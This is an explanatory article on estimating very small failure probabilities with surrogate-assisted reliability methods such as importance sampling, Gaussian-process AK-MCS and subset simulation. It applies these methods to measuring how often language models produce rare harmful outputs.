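# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic model behaviour with surrogate-assisted reliability methods

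## What is being estimated, and why is counting failures not enough?

Surrogate-assisted reliability methods estimate very small probabilities of failure when each test of the system takes a lot of time or computation. Engineers developed them for structures and machines that they study by computer simulation. One run may take hours, and the design may fail under only one in a million of the conditions it will meet. So they fit a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to a modest number of runs and use it to choose which conditions to simulate next. The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which gives a standard deviation for each prediction.

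In recent years researchers have tried related methods on AI systems, mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model can answer nearly every request acceptably and still, very rarely, produce something dangerous. Before releasing a model, developers would like to know how often this will happen. Whether surrogates can help depends on several things that engineers can usually take for granted, starting with exactly what the probability refers to.

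### The failure probability

Suppose each input x comes from a distribution p, which gives the probability of every possible input. The system turns x into an output, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another AI model) decides whether that output counts as the failure in question. The failure probability, P, is the chance that the judge finds a failure when the input comes from p. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) write this as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is the model, C is a yes-or-no property of its output, and x comes from the stated distribution.

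Engineers reach the same quantity through a performance function g(x), a number that is zero or below when the system fails and positive when it does not. For a beam, g might be the beam's strength minus the load on it. Let I(x) equal 1 where g(x) ≤ 0 and 0 everywhere else. Then

P = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

For text, where the possible inputs are separate strings, a sum over strings replaces the integral. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) defines the failure event the same way, as the set of inputs where g is at or below zero. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) interprets P geometrically as the volume of the failure region, with volume measured by p. A region can therefore contain an enormous number of inputs and still have a tiny P if those inputs almost never occur.

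*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) constructs a performance function for language models. It gives each reply a severity score s, higher for worse behaviour, chooses a threshold τ, and sets g = τ − s. One of the behaviours it studies is runaway length, where s is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reply. If the threshold were 4,000 tokens, a reply of 3,900 would have g = 100 and a reply of 4,200 would have g = −200. A surrogate can learn much more from these values than from a yes or no, which wouldn't show that the first reply came close to the threshold.

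The estimate depends heavily on the judge that decides which outputs count as failures. If the judge errs more often than the model fails, its errors will dominate the estimate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that gives each answer one of five scores between 0 and 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would have given the same model an equal or higher failure rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had another of the company's models grade conversations, and they present their rates as rates of what those graders flag. Catastrophes are harder to judge. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a hypothetical "catastrophe detector", and its researchers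 say they do not yet know how to build one with the properties they need.

Software testers have long called the input distribution the "operational profile" and the judge the "oracle". *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies both terms to language models. It also distinguishes reliability from safety, since a model that often makes harmless mistakes is unreliable but not dangerous. Each value of P therefore applies to one named failure, and a low value for one kind of failure is no evidence about another.

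### Two sources of chance

A beam of known strength under a known load either fails in the simulation or does not. A language model normally writes by drawing each token at random from probabilities it has just computed, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. Chance enters twice, in which input arrives and in which output the model samples for it. Write h(x) for the probability that the answer to prompt x is a failure. Then

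P = Σ p(x) h(x)

A tester can remove the second kind of chance by having the model take the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding, or temperature 0). Then h(x) is always 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the engineers' one.

Two models can have the same P of one in 100,000 for different reasons. In the first model, one prompt in 100,000 might always trigger the failure, while in the second, every prompt might trigger it once in 100,000 tries. Only the first model has a region of dangerous inputs that a surrogate could find.

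Published estimates differ in which kinds of chance they include, so readers need to check this before comparing them. Wu and Hilton work at temperature 0 and Eshra and colleagues use greedy decoding, so their probabilities concern inputs alone. Angell and colleagues estimate h(x) for a fixed prompt, as does *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of chance, because it fills arithmetic templates with random names and numbers and takes a majority vote over several sampled answers to each problem. The OpenAI study also includes both, because it cuts real conversations off after a user's message and has the new model write one fresh reply.

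A model can give a safe greedy answer to a request and still produce harmful answers when sampled. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The sampled percentages include every request with at least one harmful answer in 10,000. A request with h(x) = 0.0001 has about a 63% chance of being counted, while a greedy test would most likely have recorded it as safe.

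### The cost of direct sampling

The obvious way to estimate P is direct sampling, also known as plain Monte Carlo: draw n inputs from p, run the system on each, count the k failures and report k/n. Each run scores 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of P(1 − P). The average of n independent runs then has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing by P gives the relative error:

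relative error = √((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP)

The tester can expect to see nP failures, and the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number, however many runs succeed. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. At P = 0.00001, that means ten million runs, which Kim and colleagues also calculate. Liu and colleagues suggest around a million runs for an event this rare, but that would yield about ten failures and an error of about 32%.

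The OpenAI study gives a rough idea of how rare a failure can be before direct sampling stops working. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases, roughly 700,000 of them in the check on GPT-5.4 after its release. Their grader flagged self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 of that model's replies. That is about 26 cases, which gives an error of about 20% by the formula above, good enough for most purposes. The researchers note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance of seeing it even once is about one in ten.

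Often, then, the tester sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is P, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − P)^n, which is close to e^(−nP). This chance falls to 5% when nP reaches about 3 (2.996). After n runs without a failure, the tester can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of P above about 3/n. After a million such runs, P could still be three in a million. The runs also don't help the tester distinguish between values below that bound, such as 10^(−10) and 10^(−20), as Wu and Hilton point out.

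Real audits do worse than 3/n because they miss some failures. Williams and colleagues audited 700,000 conversations, for which the rule would give a bound of about four in a million. But they were looking for new types of misbehaviour, and assumed that their audit would reliably catch a type only if it occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new types at once. Together, these assumptions raised the smallest rate they could expect to detect to about 29 in a million.

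Whether such rates matter depends on how much people use the system. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in July of that year, when over half a billion people were using its tools. Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users, over 4x from last year* cites a company figure of more than three billion messages a day. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports more than a billion users by 2026, so the daily count is probably now at least 2.5 billion. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message happens 2,500 times a day. A developer who saw no failures in a million test runs could not rule out 7,500 a day, even if the test inputs matched what people send.

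| Failure probability | Runs for a 10% relative error | Clean runs for a 95% upper bound at this level | Failures per day at 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 billion | 300 million | 25 |

### Importance sampling

Direct sampling is wasteful because nearly every run goes to an input that was never going to fail. Importance sampling draws from another distribution q, the proposal distribution, under which failures are common, and then corrects for the distortion. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q(x):

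P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q in which each failure counts for p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. A failure on an input that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p therefore counts for a thousandth. The same identity works for outputs. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

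Suppose one input in 10,000 is of a risky kind on which the model fails 10% of the time, and the model never fails on other inputs. Then P = 0.00001.

- Direct sampling: 10,000,000 runs contain about 1,000 risky inputs and 100 failures, and 100/10,000,000 = 0.00001.
- Importance sampling with risky inputs in half the draws: 2,000 runs contain about 1,000 risky inputs and 100 failures, each with weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and 100 × 0.0002/2,000 = 0.00001.

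Both estimates have an error of about 10%, and the second needs one five-thousandth of the runs.

The identity holds only if q gives some probability to every input that can fail. If a proposal leaves out part of the failure region, the estimate leaves it out too, and the tester can't detect the omission from the data. Even a proposal that meets the condition can give a misleading estimate. If ordinary inputs in the example also failed once in 100,000 times, P would double to about 0.00002. About 1,000 of the 2,000 runs would use ordinary inputs. In 99 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment, none of these would fail, and the tester would report about 0.00001, half the true value. In the remaining one, an ordinary input would fail with a weight of about 2, and the estimate would jump to about 0.001, fifty times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions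 is correct, but a tester usually has only one repetition. Kim and colleagues mix some of the original distribution into their proposal to keep the weights bounded. Without that precaution, one unexpected failure can have a weight in the thousands rather than 2.

The weights also distinguish estimation from red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A red team may find hundreds of failures, but nobody can convert them into a rate without knowing p and q. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction between finding one failure and estimating its probability.

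The best possible proposal would produce only failures, in proportion to their original probabilities. Nobody can construct it without already knowing where the failures are, so practical methods approximate it. Surrogates and Markov chain sampling can both help. A Markov chain sampler starts from one input and repeatedly tries a small change, which it accepts or rejects by a rule that makes it visit inputs, in the long run, in proportion to their probability under the target distribution. Wu and Hilton sample prompts this way, replacing one token at a time.

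A small change is easy to define for the load on a beam but much harder to define for a sentence. Language models represent each token as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so researchers can measure the distance between tokens. Eshra and colleagues turn random vectors into prompts by picking the tokens with the nearest embeddings. As the model processes a prompt, it computes many more lists of numbers, called activations. Wu and Hilton also fit a probability distribution to activations from ordinary runs and use its tail to estimate the probability of a rare output. They wanted such a method because importance sampling returns an estimate of zero unless it finds at least one failing input.

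## How do engineers estimate a tiny failure probability with a surrogate?

Engineers could estimate small failure probabilities long before surrogates became popular, using methods such as the first-order reliability method (FORM), which dates from the 1970s. FORM needs no random sampling. It finds the most likely failure point and calculates the probability from that point alone. The estimate is badly wrong when the failure boundary, the set of inputs where the performance function g is zero, has an awkward shape. Surrogate methods are more accurate in these cases because they learn the whole boundary.

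### The first-order reliability method

FORM begins by putting all the inputs on a common scale. Let F(x) be the probability that an input, such as the load on a beam, is at most x, and let Φ(z) be the same probability for a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The engineer replaces x with

u = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

A load that only one in a thousand exceeds becomes the standard normal value u = 3.09, whatever distribution loads follow. Engineers can transform independent inputs one at a time, but dependent inputs need a more elaborate method.

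On the new scale, the probability density depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. The failing input nearest the origin is therefore the one with the highest density. Engineers call this input the design point and its distance from the origin the reliability index, β. They find the design point with an optimisation routine that minimises the distance while keeping g at zero.

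FORM then treats the boundary as a flat surface through the design point, at right angles to the line from the origin, with everything beyond it failing. Position along any one line through the origin is itself a standard normal variable, so

P ≈ Φ(−β)

A β of 3 gives a failure probability of 0.00135, and a β of 5 gives about 0.0000003. The second-order version, SORM, also corrects for the curvature of the boundary at the design point.

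Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, describe two situations in which these approximations break down: a strongly nonlinear g, and several separate ways to fail. A standard test problem, the four-branch function, has several ways to fail. It has two standard normal inputs, and g is the smallest of these four expressions:

- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)/√2
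- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- (x₁ − x₂) + 6/√2
- (x₂ − x₁) + 6/√2

The function represents a system with four components that fails if any one of them fails. Each component has its own failure boundary, and the closest point on each boundary is exactly 3 from the origin, in a different direction. FORM finds one of these four points and returns Φ(−3) = 0.00135. *An active-learning algorithm that combines sparse polynomial chaos expansions and bootstrap* (2017) gives a reference value of 0.00446, from 100 million direct samples, so FORM misses more than two-thirds of the probability.

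The error can be far larger with many inputs. With 100 standard normal inputs, a random point typically lies about 10 from the origin. Suppose the system fails whenever the point is more than 12 from the origin, in any direction. The true probability of failure is about 0.003, but FORM would return Φ(−12), about 2 × 10^(−33), because it counts only points more than 12 out along a single direction. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, reject relying on a single most probable point as too restrictive for the aircraft simulations they study.

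### Gaussian process regression

To learn the whole boundary from a few dozen runs, engineers need predictions of g at inputs they have not run, and some measure of how far to trust each one. Gaussian process regression, also called Kriging, supplies both. It treats g as a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The analyst chooses an average value m and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between g(x) and g(x′). A common kernel is

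k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²))

Here s measures how much g typically differs from m, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the outputs at two inputs become unrelated as the inputs move apart.

Suppose the engineer has run the simulation at n inputs and collected the outputs in a list y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between those inputs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each of them. Conditioning on the outputs leaves a normal distribution for g(x), with

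mean: μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

variance: σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

After only one run, with output y₁, the formulas simplify to μ = m + ρ(y₁ − m) and σ² = s²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between g at the new input and g at the input already run. At the input already run, ρ is 1, so the prediction equals the known output and the standard deviation is zero. Far from that input, ρ is close to 0, so the prediction is close to m and the standard deviation is close to s. With more runs, the prediction matches every known output, and the standard deviation rises between the inputs already run.

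The variance formula does not include the outputs y, so for a given kernel σ depends only on where the runs were. A surprising output can increase σ only indirectly, because the software usually re-estimates m, s and ℓ after each run by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed outputs most probable. If the estimated length scale is too long, σ will be too small in the gaps between runs. Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026) point out in *AK-MCS-C2* that σ measures uncertainty under the Gaussian process's own assumptions and is not a guarantee about the true error.

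### AK-MCS step by step

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, combined this kind of surrogate with direct sampling. The name stands for active learning with Kriging and Monte Carlo simulation. "Active learning" means that the results so far determine which input to run next. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a large pool of candidate inputs, perhaps a million, from the input distribution p. Do not run any of them yet.
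2. Run the simulation on a small initial set of inputs. Moustapha and colleagues used ten, or twice the number of input variables if that was larger.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to all the runs so far.
4. Compute U(x) = |μ(x)|/σ(x) for every candidate not yet run.
5. If the smallest U is below 2, run the simulation on that candidate and go back to step 3.
6. Once every remaining candidate has a U of at least 2, count the candidates with μ(x) ≤ 0 and divide by the size of the pool.

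The final count is ordinary direct sampling, except that the surrogate classifies nearly all the candidates. The relative sampling error is still about 1/√(NP) for a pool of N candidates, so the pool must be as large as direct sampling would require. If it contains too few failures, the engineer adds more candidates, which takes little compute, and continues.

The method saves simulation runs because the count depends only on the sign of g. If the surrogate predicts 900 where the true value is 1,000, the count doesn't change because both values are positive. U is small where the sign is in doubt, either because the predicted value is close to zero or because σ is large, so the method runs the simulation at those points. Statisticians call this kind of rule for choosing the next run a learning function or an acquisition function.

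The threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution. Suppose μ(x) is positive, so that the surrogate classifies x as safe. The classification is wrong if g(x) is in fact zero or below. According to the surrogate, g(x) is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so

probability of a wrong sign = Φ((0 − μ)/σ) = Φ(−U)

When μ is negative, the same calculation for the other tail gives the same result. At U = 2, the probability of a wrong sign is Φ(−2) = 0.0228, or about 2.3%. Some descriptions of the rule mention 95% instead, which is the chance that g(x) lies within two standard deviations of μ, but g(x) and μ have opposite signs in only one of the two tails outside that range.

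The 2.3% is a ceiling on the chance that any one candidate has the wrong sign, and it does not bound the error in P. If a million candidates all had a U of 2, about 23,000 would have the wrong sign, many more than the roughly 4,500 real failures in a four-branch pool of that size. In practice, most candidates lie far from the boundary and have a much higher U. The ceiling also depends on σ being accurate, and σ can be badly wrong in places where nobody has run the simulation.

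### A worked example

Let x be one standard normal input, and let the system fail when x exceeds 3.5, so that g(x) = 3.5 − x. The exact failure probability P is Φ(−3.5), or about 0.00023. FORM gives P exactly because the boundary is a single point at distance 3.5 from the origin. Direct sampling needs about 100/P runs for a 10% error, or about 430,000 runs here.

Now suppose the tester can run g but doesn't know its formula. The tester has a pool of a million candidates and models g with a Gaussian process whose parameters are fixed at m = 3.5, s = 3 and ℓ = 3 to keep the arithmetic simple. The tester first runs g at −3 and 3.

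- Two runs: the outputs are 6.5 and 0.5. The predicted mean is above zero everywhere, so the first estimate of P is zero. U is lowest, at about 0.42, around x = 4.4 to 4.5, where the pool has only a handful of candidates. Suppose the lowest value belongs to one at 4.5.
- Three runs: g(4.5) = −1, a failure. The predicted mean now crosses zero at about 3.39, which gives an estimate of 0.00035, 49% too high. U is close to zero at the crossing, so the next run goes there.
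- Four runs: g(3.39) = 0.11, which is safe. The crossing moves to about 3.50, and the surrogate's contribution to the error falls below 1%.

A few candidates beside the boundary would still have a U below 2, so the procedure would continue a little longer without changing the estimate much. Most of the remaining error comes from the pool, which contains about 233 failures, giving a relative error of 6.6%.

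The estimate after three runs was so poor because tail probabilities are very sensitive to the position of the boundary. If the surrogate puts the boundary at 3.4 instead of 3.5, the estimate rises by 45%; at 3.6, it falls by 32%. Near 3.5, each shift of 0.01 changes P by almost 4%, so the boundary must be within about 0.03 of its true position for the estimate to be within 10%. The sensitivity is greater for rarer failures. If the true boundary is at 5, placing it 0.1 too low raises the estimate by 67%, and placing it 0.1 too high lowers the estimate by 41%.

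### Other ways to choose the next run

Because U is a ratio, it doesn't reflect the absolute size of σ. Suppose candidate A lies among earlier runs, with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, so its U is 1. Candidate B lies in an unexplored region, with μ = 2 and σ = 1, so its U is 2. AK-MCS would run A and could stop without ever running B, even though B's region may contain failures that the earlier runs did not reveal.

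The expected feasibility function (EFF), which Bichon and colleagues introduced in 2008, gives more weight to such regions. Let G(x) be a normal variable with the surrogate's mean and standard deviation at x. Then

EFF(x) = E[max(2σ(x) − |G(x)|, 0)]

The score is high when g(x) is probably close to zero, and for a given U it grows in proportion to σ. In the example, A scores about 0.09 and B about 0.38, so B is evaluated first. Engineers usually stop when no candidate scores above 0.001. Since EFF has the same units as g, this threshold is a thousand times stricter when g is a displacement in millimetres than when it is the same displacement in metres.

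Booth and Renganathan use classification entropy, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of failure at x. For a Gaussian process, q is Φ(−U) or 1 − Φ(−U). The entropy falls as U rises, so the point with the highest entropy in a fixed pool is also the point with the smallest U.

All these scores use only the surrogate's prediction at the candidate itself. Stepwise uncertainty reduction instead chooses the run that is expected to leave the least uncertainty about P. For each possible run, the algorithm updates the surrogate as if each output that is plausible under the surrogate had occurred, and computes how uncertain P would then be. One run near a long, poorly known stretch of the boundary can determine the sign of thousands of candidates, and U does not account for this benefit.

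The drawback is that each candidate requires many hypothetical updates, each with its own calculation over a large sample of inputs. Moran and Morato (2026), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning*, note that the simpler scores require far less computation and often perform about as well. Spending an extra hour choosing the next simulation is worthwhile if that simulation takes a day, but not if it takes a second.

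Jaber and colleagues compared U and EFF on several test problems, with 50 repetitions each, and neither was reliably better. On an oscillator with six inputs, U took a median of 118 runs and gave an estimate 1.7% too low, while EFF stopped after 32 runs with an estimate 5.5% too high. The other difficult case was a modified Rastrigin function, where failure is not rare, with a probability of about 7%, but the failure region consists of many separate islands. EFF used 564 runs and came within 1% of the true value, while U stopped after 409 runs with an estimate 25.7% too low. The surrogate's uncertainty had become low around the islands it had found, and every candidate on the undiscovered islands passed the U ≥ 2 test with the wrong predicted sign.

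### When to stop

On problems with a simpler boundary, the U ≥ 2 rule tends instead to require runs that hardly change the answer, because it requires near-certainty about every candidate, including the few that lie almost exactly on the boundary. *REAK* (2020) replaces it with a limit on the estimated share of wrong classifications. On the four-branch function, this reduced the number of runs from 125 to 60, while the error rose from 0.01% to 2.16%. The saving in runs justifies the larger error, since a pool of a million candidates has a sampling error of about 1.5% on this problem anyway.

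Other stopping rules use the estimate itself. An engineer can recount the failures with μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ instead of μ, and stop when the two results are close. The gap between them measures how much the surrogate's uncertainty affects the estimate of P, though it still relies on σ. Alternatively, the engineer can stop when the estimate has barely changed over several runs. This rule doesn't need σ, but it may end the search too early if the surrogate has settled on the wrong boundary. Booth and Renganathan found that the surrogate's boundary soon stops improving much, leaving some nearby inputs on the wrong side. Engineers have several ways to correct for such errors afterwards.

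### Results on the four-branch function

The AK-MCS paper tested the method on the four-branch function. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, reprint its results beside those of their own method, a form of stepwise uncertainty reduction. The comparison also includes directional sampling, which searches for the boundary along random rays from the origin.

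| Method | Simulation runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1,000,000 | 0.004416 |
| AK-MCS with U | 126 | 0.004416 |
| AK-MCS with EFF | 124 | 0.004412 |
| Importance sampling | 1,469 | 0.0049 |
| Importance sampling with a neural network | 52 | 0.0057 |
| Directional sampling | 52 | 0.0045 |
| Directional sampling with a spline | 145 | 0.0024 |
| Agrell and Dahl, stopping at 10% uncertainty | 35 | 0.00416 to 0.00455 |
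| Agrell and Dahl, stopping at 2.5% uncertainty | 65 | 0.00435 to 0.00444 |

AK-MCS matched the direct sampling estimate to four digits with about 1/8,000 as many runs. The match shows that the surrogate classified the candidates almost perfectly. It does not show that the probability is accurate to four digits, and both estimates are about 1% below the reference value from 100 million samples.

The table also shows that fitting a surrogate to the simulation does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The spline, a smooth curve fitted in pieces, nearly halved the estimate, and the neural network raised it by more than a quarter. Plain directional sampling did well without a surrogate, probably because this boundary surrounds the origin and most rays soon meet it.

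Agrell and Dahl gave their Gaussian process a cautious initial mean of −1, so it treated every input as a failure until nearby runs showed otherwise. An estimate that starts too high and comes down is safer than one that starts at zero, as in the worked example. Their ranges, two standard deviations either side of the mean, contained the direct sampling value at every stopping point.

Later repetitions broadly agree with the original figures. *Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment* (2020) reports that, over 100 repetitions, U needed an average of 128 runs and EFF needed 144. Its own method, which tracks the variance of the estimate, needed about half as many. Jaber and colleagues needed only 59 and 51 runs, but they used a pool of 10,000 candidates, which leaves fewer near the boundary to classify. A pool of that size contains only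 about 45 failures, so their individual estimates varied by 17% to 18% between repetitions, even though the median was within 2% of the true value.

### A benchmark of 39 strategies

Success on one function with two inputs is weak evidence that a method will work on engineering problems in general. Moustapha and colleagues ran a much broader test. They divided methods like AK-MCS into four interchangeable parts: the surrogate, the algorithm that estimates P from it, the learning function and the stopping rule. Combining the common options for each part gave 39 strategies, which they applied to 20 problems. They repeated nearly every analysis 15 times, running more than 11,000 in total.

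The 20 problems had between 2 and 100 inputs, and failure probabilities from about 3 in 100 down to about 1 in 10 million. Eight had only two inputs, half had six or fewer, and only one had more than 40. Eighteen were mathematical formulas, and the other two simulated a 172-bar transmission tower. After the initial runs, each strategy could use up to 100 more runs plus ten per input, or 120 for a problem with two inputs and 1,100 for the one with 100.

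No strategy was best on every problem. The most accurate strategy overall combined the U function with PC-Kriging, a Gaussian process whose average is a fitted polynomial instead of a constant. It estimated P by subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, and stopped only when the estimate was both stable and tightly bounded. The team also entered this combination in a challenge run by the Dutch research organisation TNO, in which nine groups estimated failure probabilities for 27 functions they could query but not see. The combination was the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of them.

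Ordinary Kriging, the surrogate in AK-MCS, did noticeably worse on problems with 20 or more inputs. With that many dimensions, every new point is far from all the earlier runs, so σ hardly shrinks as runs accumulate. EFF also got worse as the number of inputs grew, while U was largely unaffected.

Direct sampling from the surrogate was a poor choice for the rarest failures, even though the benchmark allowed up to ten million samples. If P is 3 in 10 million, a pool of that size contains about three failures, which is too few for a reliable estimate however accurate the surrogate is. This limits the original AK-MCS, so *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* replaces the Monte Carlo pool to target probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion.

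Moustapha and colleagues also ran the sampling algorithms on the original functions, without surrogates, and the algorithms did poorly on the same problems. Importance sampling, for instance, drew its samples around a single design point and failed on a problem with four separate failure regions. The researchers concluded that the surrogate was never the main cause of failure. That conclusion may depend on the choice of problems, since on the Rastrigin function the method missed a quarter of the failure probability because the surrogate underestimated its own error.

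The benchmark's measure of accuracy is also more lenient than it looks, because it scores errors in β rather than in P. When it ranks strategies by the number of runs, it accepts any result within 5% of the true β. If the true β is 3.5, a 5% error makes the estimated probability 90% too high or 49% too low. But the median error in β was below 1% on most problems, which at β = 3.5 means an error in P of up to about 14%. The benchmark left out problems with hundreds or thousands of inputs because they would need special treatment, such as first reducing the number of dimensions. A single token's embedding in a language model is that large.

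## What do engineers do when the surrogate may be wrong?

A surrogate's most dangerous mistake is to miss a whole failure region. Suppose the earlier system, which has one standard normal input x and fails when x exceeds 3.5, also fails when x is below −3.5. The true failure probability is then 0.00047, twice the earlier value. The tester has run g at −3, 3, 3.39 and 4.5, and g(−3) was 6.5, which looks safe. With a length scale of 3, the Gaussian process makes a fall in g from 6.5 to zero within half a unit of x extremely unlikely. It predicts values above 6 for every candidate between −5 and −3.5, and U is above 3.5 for all of them. AK-MCS therefore stops without running any of these candidates and reports about 0.00023, half the true value. If the tester allowed more runs, the method would place them near 3.5, where they can't reveal the error.

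### Failure regions that the surrogate never learned

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured the effect of such omissions on four test functions, each with four known failure regions. Two were versions of the four-branch function. The others had 20 and 100 inputs, though only two of those inputs affected failure. Yeh compared several methods of choosing the next run, some that pick from a fixed pool, as AK-MCS does, and others that search the whole input space. All of them used the same kind of Gaussian process and, within each repetition, the same starting runs.

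An analysis stopped once the surrogate's own estimate of how many candidates it had misclassified was, twice in a row, at most 2% of the number it predicted would fail. If this never happened, the analysis stopped after about 100 runs plus ten per input. Yeh counted a region as unlearned if the final estimate of its probability was less than half or more than double the true value.

| How the analysis ended | All four regions learned | At least one region unlearned |
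|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule satisfied | 470 | 17 |
| Budget exhausted | 992 | 181 |

All 198 analyses with an unlearned region underestimated the failure probability, although overestimates in the other regions could have offset the error. Four gave a probability of zero for a system that fails 3.5 times in 1,000. Seventeen of the 198 met the stopping rule, so an engineer would have had no reason to doubt their estimates, which were 11% to 62% too low. These 17 were 3.5% of all the analyses that met the rule. Running out of budget was a poor warning sign, since it also happened in two-thirds of the analyses that had learned every region.

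How the runs were chosen made a large difference. When Yeh added one run at a time on the three smaller problems, a gradient-based search left a region unlearned in 59 of 60 analyses, probably because most of its searches ended at the same design point. AK-MCS left a region completely unsampled in only 5 of 60. But methods that pick runs from a pool, such as AK-MCS, are not safe either, since they produced 13 of the 17 wrongly accepted estimates.

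A surrogate can also miss part of a single failure region. On a simulated truss that appears to have only one design point, three search methods placed most of their runs close to that point, and their surrogates still classified other parts of the failure region as safe. Their median estimates were 31%, 73% and 92% of the true value, while AK-MCS came within 1% with the same 200 runs.

Yeh recommends choosing runs from a pool and checking whether they cover every region. That check is easy on a test function, but nobody has a list of regions to compare against for a new system. Yeh's results also don't show how often real systems have regions that a surrogate would miss.

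### Subset simulation

Engineers can avoid surrogate error altogether by running the real system at every input they classify. Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, makes this affordable for quite rare failures by approaching them through a series of less rare events. A typical version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from p and run the system on all of them.
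2. Choose a threshold γ₁ so that 10% of the inputs have g ≤ γ₁. Keep these 100 survivors.
3. Start a Markov chain from each survivor, with p as its target distribution, but reject any proposed change that takes g above γ₁. Continue until the set contains 1,000 inputs again.
4. Choose the next threshold from the new set in the same way, and repeat.
5. When the next threshold would be zero or below, stop and count the share of the current set that fails.

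The thresholds adapt to the system, so the engineer doesn't need to know in advance what values g will take. Each event contains the next, so the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

P = P(g ≤ γ₁) × P(g ≤ γ₂ | g ≤ γ₁) × … × P(g ≤ 0 | g ≤ γₘ)

Here γₘ is the last threshold above zero. Every factor except the last is 0.1 by construction.

Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input exceeds 2.35, so that g(x) = 2.35 − x and the true probability is 0.0094. Among the first 1,000 runs, the 100 lowest values of g are below about 1.07. The chains make 900 new runs to refill the set, and its 100 lowest values are below about 0.02. After another 900 runs, 930 of the 1,000 inputs in the third set fail. The estimate is

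0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093

This took 2,800 runs. If the runs in each set were independent, the relative error would be about 13%, against 20% for direct sampling with as many runs. This gain is modest, but it is much larger for rarer failures. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes six factors of 0.1 and about 5,500 runs. Each factor has a relative error of at least √(0.9/100), or 9.5%, and six independent errors of that size combine to 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to do as well. In practice, subset simulation has larger errors than these, because successive inputs in a Markov chain resemble each other.

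Multilevel splitting uses the same product. One adaptive version discards only the input with the highest g at each step, replaces it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, and moves the copy with a Markov chain. With N inputs, each step multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. Splitting also works on processes that unfold over time. The algorithm copies the partial histories that have come closest to failure and lets the copies continue independently.

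*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) gives a best possible variance for such methods that corresponds to a relative error of √(ln(1/P)/N). For N = 1,000 and a probability P of one in a million, that error is 12%. But the adaptive version would need about 13,800 replacements to reach that error, each taking at least one run of the system and often several.

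### Chains trapped in one region

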